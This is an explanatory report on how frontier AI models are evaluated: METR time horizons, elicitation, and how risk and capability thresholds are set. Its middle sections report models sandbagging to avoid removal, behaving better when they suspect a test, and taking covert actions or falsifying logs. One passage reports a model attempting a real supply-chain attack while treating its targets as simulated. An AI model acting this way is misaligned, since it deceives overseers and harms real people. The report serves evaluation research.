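A test also becomes uninformative when a model almost always succeeds. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, shows how this happens. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying experts to attempt it and averaging the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on all the tasks and fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. It measures task difficulty, not how long the model works.

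To find that crossing point, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. In January 2026 METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. Within weeks the larger collection was barely enough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

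If a model solved all 31 of the longest tasks, the rule of three would put its success rate on similar tasks at about 90% or higher. Its time horizon could still be 50 hours or 500 hours.

The same thing has happened on a separate set of tasks that models must solve without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the time horizon of OpenAI's model between eight minutes and an hour, a wide range because few of the tasks were still too hard for it. Even the bottom of that range is above the seven minutes that the same researchers had forecast models could pass by 2028.

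METR responded on November 20 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which gives new measurements of abilities that could speed up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, explains that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, gives the main estimates: recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

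The open-ended tasks can measure higher levels of capability, but grading is again a problem. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of these designs useful, but also that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These findings are hard to reconcile without knowing exactly where the graders set the bar. Models have clearly improved, but a threshold based on this task would depend heavily on a few people's judgement.

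The time people need for a task is also less certain for longer tasks, since few experts will spend a week on a task just to time it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour estimate could be as low as 17 hours or as high as 92.

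Human time is an uneven measure of how hard a task is for a model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for them. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends reading the horizons alongside diagnostic plots, and METR's November update includes an appendix of diagnostics.

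The trend is more certain than the level. In every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, though he could not test whether METR had used stronger experts on the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time more. At the November pace, an error of a factor of 2.3 amounts to a little over four months of progress. That is accurate enough for forecasting when models will reach a given level, but may not be for a company that has to decide this week whether its new model has already reached it.

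## When models fail to show what they can do or would do

Suppose a company gets two reassuring results for a new model. The model completes 30 of 100 hacking tasks, well below the company's threshold of 50, and in a separate test it never tampers with the program that grades its work. Even with enough tasks and perfect grading, both results could mislead the company:

- The testers may not have brought out the model's full ability, perhaps because they left out a tool that a real attacker would use. This is weak elicitation.
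- The model may have failed some of the hacking tasks on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.
- The model may have left the grading program alone only because it recognised a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

When researchers write that a model "suspects" a test, they mean that its written reasoning or internal activity represents the situation as a possible test. They can measure this without settling whether a model has beliefs.

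### Bringing out a model's full ability

Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools, training and computing power to get the best performance from a model. A prompt that explains what counts as success can prevent failures caused by misunderstanding the task. A model that can run its own code can find and fix its mistakes instead of having to write a correct program the first time. Fine-tuning, extra training on a fairly small set of examples, can teach a model the format of a task or remove its tendency to refuse. The computing budget determines how long a model can reason and how many attempts it gets.

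If a model has a 10% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt at a task, a tester who runs the task once will usually record a failure. But the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, so an attacker who can make 20 attempts and tell which one worked will probably succeed.

The gain is usually smaller than it would be if attempts were independent, because some tasks are beyond the model. For example, METR ran GPT-5 six times on longer tasks, and it consistently solved about a third of them, consistently failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the model solved the mixed tasks half the time, it would score about 50% on a single attempt. Counting a task as solved when any of the six attempts worked would raise the score to about 67%, with the same model, prompt and tools.

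How much effort testers need to make depends on the claim. A company that claims its model won't help amateurs can test it with the prompts and tools that amateurs would use. If the claim also covers well-funded groups, testers need to try fine-tuning and a large computing budget. Users keep finding better methods after release, so a score from release week may understate what people will be able to do with the same model a year later. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act makes some allowance for this. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), it requires developers to include safety margins for uncertainties in their assessments and to use elicitation methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its testers.

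A low score shows that particular testers failed to find an ability, not that the model lacks it. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's ability, but could not set one. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on trends from earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

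METR also saw Mythos 5 occasionally misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. A clearer prompt might have prevented some of those failures, but real users write unclear prompts too, so the weakness could limit what the model does for them.

### Sandbagging with and without instruction

Sandbagging and weak elicitation both produce a low score, so testers can't tell them apart from the score alone. The UK AI Security Institute looked for sandbagging as part of its work on more than 30 frontier systems. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary of the institute's findings by the law firm CMS, reports that models could sometimes underperform strategically when testers prompted them to, but that the institute had not yet found evidence of models attempting it spontaneously.

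One experiment falls between those two cases. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published in March 2026, OpenAI describes a scenario in which its model o3 had to answer a set of questions and learned that a high score would have an unwelcome consequence, such as the company removing the ability in question and not deploying the model. Nobody told o3 to underperform or gave it a goal. The released version sandbagged in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% at an earlier stage of training.

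This is good evidence that a model can sandbag without instruction when the scenario gives it a reason. It doesn't show that models do so in ordinary tests, where nobody mentions the consequences. But companies publish their safety frameworks, so a model could learn about the incentive to sandbag from its training data.

Testers can look for sandbagging by reversing the incentive. In one version of the OpenAI scenario, a score above a certain level blocks deployment, and in the other, a score below that level blocks it. The questions are the same, so a model that isn't sandbagging should do equally well in both. OpenAI used the two versions to study o3's reasoning. As training went on, the model reasoned more and more about being in an evaluation, but only in the version where a high score would block deployment.

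Testers can also use fine-tuning to check whether a model has abilities it didn't show. If a little training on correct answers raises its score sharply, the model probably had most of the ability already. Testers can't tell from the improvement alone whether the model was sandbagging or had misunderstood the task. This hardly matters for a capability threshold, because the company should use the higher score either way. It matters a great deal for a claim about the model's conduct, because deliberately deceiving testers is itself a failure of conduct. Researchers are still comparing ways to tell the difference, and in December 2025 AISI published an exercise that evaluated ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

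### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

The simplest method is to search a model's answers, or the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that it might be being tested. In 2025, during a test of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would flatter a user's political views, the model replied, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." Fortune (2025) reported that the evaluators called the test "somewhat clumsy".

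Suspicion has since become common in some tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, is based on the UK institute's testing of models before release. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. This was a single test, and a model that considers the possibility may go on to reject it.

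Counts of stated suspicion miss any suspicion a model doesn't write down, and they can miss suspicion it expresses in unfamiliar words. OpenAI found that o3 increasingly used terms such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might oversee or score it, and its researchers had to read many transcripts by hand to notice. A falling count is therefore hard to interpret. Forkast reported that Apollo Research found stated awareness in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have been less suspicious or may have stated its suspicions less often.

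Researchers can also ask a model directly whether a conversation is a test. In a study by Apollo Research and the research programme MATS, earlier models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished tests from real use nearly as well as people did. They also overestimated how likely it was that they were being tested, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. Asking may itself make a model suspect a test when it otherwise would not, and the answer may have little to do with what the model does during a task.

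A model's actions can differ greatly from what its answers suggest. During a cybersecurity test at the UK institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they rely on, against real people unconnected with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A tester who relied on those answers would have expected much better behaviour.

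The remaining method is to examine a model's internal activity. Researchers compare this activity on prompts that look like tests and prompts that don't, find a pattern that distinguishes the two, and look for that pattern in new transcripts. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview and found unstated awareness of being tested in 6.5% of cases and stated awareness in 0.8%. Another Anthropic method, which translates internal activity into text, showed signs of this awareness 16% of the time, even though the model never mentioned it.

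These methods can miss cases too. A pattern that researchers find in one style of test may not appear when a model recognises a different style. The pattern may also track another feature that tests share, such as formal wording, rather than the model's recognition of a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

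The results also depend on what researchers count. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, an AI judge linked internal signs of awareness to a specific choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. This is compatible with the UK institute's figure of 96%. The tests were different, and the institute counted every case in which the model considered that it might be in a test, while Anthropic counted only those in which awareness seemed to affect a decision.

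### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still do exactly what it would have done anyway. Even Anthropic's 43% doesn't establish whether awareness changed the model's behaviour, because the judge inferred from each transcript that awareness had shaped a choice, without a second transcript to show what the model would have done otherwise. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a blog post by cheema (2026), makes a similar criticism, arguing that the company offers little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

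To find out whether a model looks safer because it is aware of being tested, researchers need to change only that awareness and compare the results on the same task. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this with o3 by editing its written reasoning. When they removed reasoning about being in an evaluation, the rate of covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning in a reverse experiment, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Awareness did make the model look safer in this case, and a tester who saw only the 13.2% would have underestimated the rate of covert actions without it by nearly half.

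Evaluators can also compare a model's behaviour under different prompts, which takes less work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the line was added, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, covers one task, and uses the line that had seemed most revealing in earlier experiments.

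OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' success in tests with their success in similar situations in real use. In each test, an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in the tests, which therefore overstated the risk. People usually worry that evaluation awareness will make tests understate it.

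Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved its success rate in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often misstated the purpose. For example, a model may guess that a test rewards obedience when the testers hope it will refuse. The effect of describing the purpose could also help explain the Fable 5.2 result, because the added line states that the benchmark measures behaviour, which comes close to revealing its purpose.

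These experiments show that awareness can make a model look better, make it look worse or have no effect, so testers can't correct a result by subtracting a standard amount. They need to run the comparison on the model and the test in question.

Bad behaviour in a test is important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes everything as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as such, and the July incident supports them because the model involved treated real people as simulated. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when a model suspects it is being tested, because it may behave worse when it thinks the situation is real.

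### Models that respond to who is asking

A model can also change its behaviour in response to other features of its situation, without mentioning them. In August 2026, researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that models behave differently depending on who appears to be using them. Models often have this information. The coding assistant Claude Code, for example, includes the user's account email address in the text the model reads.

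In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude 280 user identities in four groups of 70. The groups were well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers; invented people with the same employers; celebrities from outside AI; and a sample of ordinary Americans. For each identity, Claude predicted its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard questions, graded an assistant's answers and responded to borderline harmful requests. None of the tasks depended on who the user was, so any consistent difference from the results for ordinary users was a response to the identity.

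The average effects were small. With the well-known AI people, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had predicted fell by 1.4 percentage points. Its estimated chance of solving hard problems fell by 1.5 points, and its grades fell by 0.11 on a ten-point scale. These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, but on their own they would rarely change an evaluation's conclusion.

Some individuals had much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its predictions fell by 5.0 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. It was 14 points more likely to treat them as suspicious with the linguist Emily Bender. Luck partly determines which identities come top in any ranking of 280, but the fall in confidence for Askell was nearly eight standard deviations outside the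 range for ordinary users, and 22 of 24 models from several developers also reported lower confidence with her than with an ordinary user.

The newest Claude and GPT models in the study mentioned the user's identity or a possible test in less than 3% of their reasoning, but their behaviour still changed. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko in the Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

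Zhong and colleagues found no obvious harm in these scenarios, and several of their measures use models' self-reports, which may not match their behavior. The more practical concern is that many alignment tests use made-up people and companies. Those tests would not show whether a model behaves differently with a real head of safety research than with an invented one.

### Partial remedies

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, simulations of deployment, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. It acknowledges that each approach has limitations.

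One remedy is to make tests more realistic, with believable files, names and mistakes, so that a model has fewer clues that it is being tested. This takes more work as models get better at spotting the remaining clues. Realistic tests can also be dangerous if testers connect them to the real world, as the UK institute's incident showed. A model that overestimates how often it is tested may still treat even a very realistic test as a test.

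Another approach is to start from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had a new OpenAI model write the next reply. They compared the rate of misbehaviour in these replies with the rate after release. In the simulated conversations, the models showed signs of evaluation awareness about as rarely as in real use. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts.

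The method was less reliable at predicting exact rates. For a form of cheating called "calculator hacking", it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues think this was mainly because their simulated environment did not match the real one closely enough. They also found no evidence that, across the 20 kinds of misbehaviour they tracked, the method was more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

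Steinhardt's caution that sampling real interactions "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen" may be too pessimistic, since Williams and colleagues found that their method would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. But past conversations can only reveal problems in things people already do with models, and a sample may miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues set their limit for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of replies, which would allow 30,000 failures in a billion.

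Testers who can examine a model's internals can try to suppress its awareness of being tested, as well as measure it. Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with this awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. Testers need this kind of comparison, and they can make it even when a model never mentions a test. However, suppressing a pattern may affect other behaviour, and testers can't be sure they have removed all the awareness. Outside evaluators also need access to the internals.

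Testing throughout training lets developers see when a model becomes aware that it is being tested and compare versions of the same model. OpenAI found that the rate at which o3 stated this awareness in alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during training meant to improve its capabilities, which included no alignment tests. Earlier versions may more openly state that they suspect a test, but they are not the model the company will release, and later training can change abilities and behavior.

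Developers can also be unsure what safety training has changed in a model. In one scenario that put o3 under pressure to falsify a log, the model did something misaligned in 95.2% of samples before safety training, and in 54.9% it reasoned about how someone might be scoring or overseeing it. In the released version, those figures were 0.7% and 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its reasoning about oversight. In March 2026, OpenAI was still working on a way to tell which had happened.

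## How risk and capability thresholds are set

A company that promises extra safeguards for any model that can complete half of a set of hacking tasks should be able to explain why it chose half and not a third. A good explanation would start with how much harm people will tolerate, then show how success on the tasks relates to that harm. Few current thresholds come with such an explanation, mainly because computing power and test scores are much easier to measure than harm.

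Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts about four kinds of threshold:

- A training compute threshold is an amount of computing that goes into training a model.
- A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers further assessment, safeguards or a halt.
- A red line is an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.
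- A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm.

### Limits on training compute

Developers measure training compute by counting arithmetic operations. For pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, a common rule of thumb is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training a hypothetical model with 300 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

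The EU's AI Act has a special tier for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", with a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy's comparison of EU and Californian law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a model between the two thresholds would exceed only the EU's. California's total includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, according to the California Department of Technology. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties under SB 53. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

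Lawmakers like compute as a threshold because a developer can work it out before training starts, and an outsider who knows how many chips ran for how long can roughly check it. California's law requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to favour definitions that developers can apply early and simply and that other people can verify.

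But compute is only a rough proxy for risk. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and a more capable model can do more harm, but neither link is tight. Better training methods achieve the same capability with fewer operations. A model can also improve by reasoning for longer when someone uses it, which a count of training operations leaves out. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws built around the scale of pretraining would become less effective as companies turned to this kind of reasoning. He also saw growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall". That now looks wrong, but his warning about the laws looks stronger than when he made it.

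In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with no more than 10²⁶ operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum post, cites a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that this figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter on the post noted that the company's largest models may still exceed 10²⁶. California's law covers a developer once it has started training a single model above that threshold, so Anthropic may well be covered anyway. However, duties that apply only to individual models above the threshold could still miss some of the world's most capable models.

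The experts in the survey disagreed about the role of compute. Some valued it as easy to measure and verify, while others thought companies could game it and that it would soon become ineffective. They widely agreed that compute alone should not be used to decide that a model's risk is unacceptable. It is probably best used as a cheap filter to decide which developers must run more expensive tests, as long as officials lower the threshold as efficiency improves.

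OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a measure closer to ability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggests that companies compare their models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Companies could agree not to go below a given loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea but points out that loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns from reinforcement learning.

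Models with almost the same loss can differ widely in capability, according to figures from Kaplan's article in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on the general capability index that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also worries that companies could easily make their loss look worse, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. He would track loss together with a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

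### What the companies' thresholds say

Capability thresholds are tied more closely to the harm. The three leading American developers all have one for help with chemical and biological weapons. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 applies this threshold to systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophe. It gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background.

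OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats, compared with what they could do with 2021 tools. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its framework, a model reached the first level for these weapons if its help to actors with low to medium resources resulted in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the critical levels and adds lower "tracked" ones in some domains.

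None of the three contains a number, and the words "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe" leave much to the judgment of whoever applies them. Google DeepMind's wording is closest to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm, which depends on how likely an attack is as well as on how much the model helps.

OpenAI's wording has a different advantage, a fixed baseline. If a company compared each new model only with the one before, and each raised a novice's chance of success by a tenth, no single release would look alarming, but after ten releases the chance would be about 2.6 times what it was originally. Anthropic also uses a fixed baseline, the best AI models of 2023, but only in its separate threshold for novel weapons.

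Because the thresholds are described in words, a company can take time to decide whether a model has reached one. OpenAI first announced that its model Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, then ran more evaluations. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached it. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

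Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level, and the 2025 framework contained little detail on how to handle it. According to the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the framework had yet to specify responses to Critical thresholds. Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was working on a new version, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

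Capability thresholds depend on tests, so they share the tests' weaknesses. With weak elicitation, a model can cross a threshold undetected, so a careful company would act some distance below it. Nobody has a good way to set that distance. Anthropic's first policy included a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish that margin and that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions"; it relied on observation and rough predictions.

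A company can also change its own thresholds. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The revision may well have been an improvement, but without a stated level of tolerable risk, outsiders have little basis for judging whether a change corrects a threshold or loosens it.

### Working back from a tolerable risk

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose that a company first define how much risk is too much. For example, it could require that the chance of cybercriminals using a model to cause a certain amount of damage not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. The company would use that limit to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. They recommend this indirect approach because risk thresholds are more principled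 but much harder to evaluate reliably.

The arithmetic is simple. All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that groups make N attempts a year at some kind of attack, that each attempt has a chance p₀ of success without the model and p₁ with it, and that society will tolerate T extra successful attacks a year. Then

N × (p₁ − p₀) ≤ T

If there are 20 attempts a year and the tolerance is 0.01 extra successful attacks a year (one per century), the model may raise the chance of success per attempt by at most 0.01 ÷ 20 = 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points.

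The answer depends heavily on the number of attempts:

| Assumed attempts a year | Largest permitted rise in the chance of success per attempt |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20 | 0.05 percentage points |
| 200 | 0.005 percentage points |

Two analysts who agree about what is tolerable could therefore set limits a hundred times apart. The number of attempts is also one of the hardest things to find out, because people who plan attacks hide them and many give up early.

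The model may also change the number of attempts. If the chance of success without AI is 0.1%, 20 attempts a year produce 0.02 successful attacks on average. If the model leads to ten more attempts without improving anyone's chances, the average rises to 0.03, which uses up the whole tolerance. A laboratory trial can't detect this effect because it recruits people and gives them a task.

On the same assumptions, the limit allows the model to raise the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.15%. To test for a difference that small by the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), researchers would need about 78,000 people in each group.

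They can do better by splitting an attempt into stages. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of obtaining materials, a 5% chance of then producing the weapon, and a 20% chance of then using it successfully. The chance of completing all three stages is 0.1%. If the model helps only with production, the limit allows the chance at that stage to rise from 5% to 7.5%. A trial could detect that rise with about 1,500 people in each group, still roughly ten times the 153 in the whole Active Site trial. The company could then look for a cheaper test, such as a benchmark, whose scores track success at production, and set its capability threshold as a score on that test.

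Each step in deriving a threshold adds an assumption. If the model raises the chance of success at every stage by a relative 15%, the combined effect slightly exceeds the limit, even though no single stage looks concerning. The tolerance should also depend on severity, since 0.01 extra attacks a year means ten expected deaths a year if an attack kills a thousand people and 10,000 if it kills a million. If ten developers each reach a tolerance of 0.01, the total could be as high as 0.1 extra attacks a year, although it would be lower if attackers used only the best model.

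The calculation is too uncertain to be a good way to decide on a particular release, but it is more useful for exposing disagreements. An official who sees the inputs can ask why a company assumed 20 attempts, and an intelligence agency may have a better figure. Officials can't challenge specific assumptions in this way when a threshold is defined only by the word "significantly".

### Why reactors and aircraft have numbers

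Regulators in other industries do set numerical limits, and in a similar way. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living near a plant already face. Engineers can't easily design to a goal like that, so the commission uses simpler figures to support it, including a limit of about one severely damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

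Aviation has an even closer parallel. In their guidance, American and European regulators ask that any failure that would destroy an airliner have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The number comes from accident records. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures of this kind, so they allowed each a hundredth of that rate, or about one per billion hours.

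Engineers could not confirm a failure rate of one in a billion per flight hour by flying, because by the rule of three that would take about three billion hours without a failure. They instead combine the failure rates of parts, which they know from tests and long service. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

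Frontier AI developers have very little of the evidence that aviation uses to set risk thresholds. They have no accident record from which to calculate how often AI helps someone cause a catastrophe. They can't multiply the failure rates of two safeguards to estimate how often both will fail if the same trick might get past both. A frontier model may have a successor within months, which leaves less time to gather evidence than for a type of airliner that stays in service for decades. Attackers also look for weak points, which makes failures harder to predict than those caused by metal fatigue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because of the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability.

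Calculated risks can be too low even in a mature industry with good data. Commercial nuclear reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. At the American figure of one core melt per 10,000 reactor-years, about two cores should have melted, but at least five have: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. This doesn't refute the American figure, because most of the world's reactors were never subject to it.

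A numerical limit on AI risk might be workable for fraud and ordinary cybercrime long before anyone could defend one for pandemics. Fraud and cybercrime happen constantly, and insurers and police record many of the losses, so these risks are easier to measure.

### The case for limits in words

Anthropic decided against fixing numbers or tests in advance. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's policy matched capability levels with required safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put them in place. The 2026 rewrite instead recommends that a developer past a given threshold make "a strong argument" that the danger stays low. For the weapons threshold, the developer would have to argue that using or stealing the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic says it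 chose this approach because it can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough.

There are good reasons for this. A fixed test goes out of date, as METR's tasks did within weeks, and a company can technically meet a numerical limit by choosing a convenient estimate of the number of attempts. The experts surveyed seem to have had similar doubts. When asked about eight possible qualities of a threshold, they gave the least support to "quantitative" and the most to "verifiable".

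When thresholds are set in words, people will disagree about what counts as a strong argument, as Anthropic admits. Its threshold for AI research does include a number, a doubling of the rate of progress, but the company still has to judge whether AI caused the doubling. Setting thresholds in words also makes it easy to avoid the question of how much risk is acceptable, because "low" sounds reassuring at any level. California's law covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, but doesn't specify what probability of such harm would be too high.

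A company could combine the two approaches by keeping its trigger in words, so that it can respond to dangers that no test anticipated, and publishing the estimate of tolerable risk it used to interpret that wording. Readers could then see whether "significantly" meant one extra attack in a century or one in a decade.

### Who should choose the tolerable risk

Engineers can estimate a risk, but whether it is worth taking depends on who benefits and who would be harmed. Companies now mostly decide this for themselves. They know the most about their models, but they lose money if a strict threshold delays a release. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the new version of the framework as an improvement but finds that it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

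Companies have influenced the vocabulary too. Schuett and colleagues based their definition of a capability threshold partly on work by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Under that definition, a threshold includes the safeguards that would be adequate for the capability. This is a sensible way to organise a company's decisions, but it means that whoever sets the threshold also decides what protection is enough. The forum's members have an interest in both decisions.

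The experts surveyed generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They were particularly concerned about conflicts of interest, because a company that wants to stay below a threshold may underestimate a risk, deliberately or not. They wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce, and most thought companies should tell the public when a model exceeds one.

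These views deserve some caution. The researchers invited 379 people, many of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 116 finished the survey. It ran in autumn 2024, before models had broken into real companies' systems. Schuett and colleagues also point out that they never asked directly whether thresholds are appropriate, so their questions may have suggested that thresholds are.

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice for setting thresholds, because they answer to elected politicians and can apply the same limit to every developer. Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion in its policy for a different reason. The total risk depends on all developers, so one company's strict limit may achieve little if others ignore it. Anthropic thinks third parties should decide which developers have to argue for their systems' safety and which arguments are adequate.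 It also no longer commits to following its own industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

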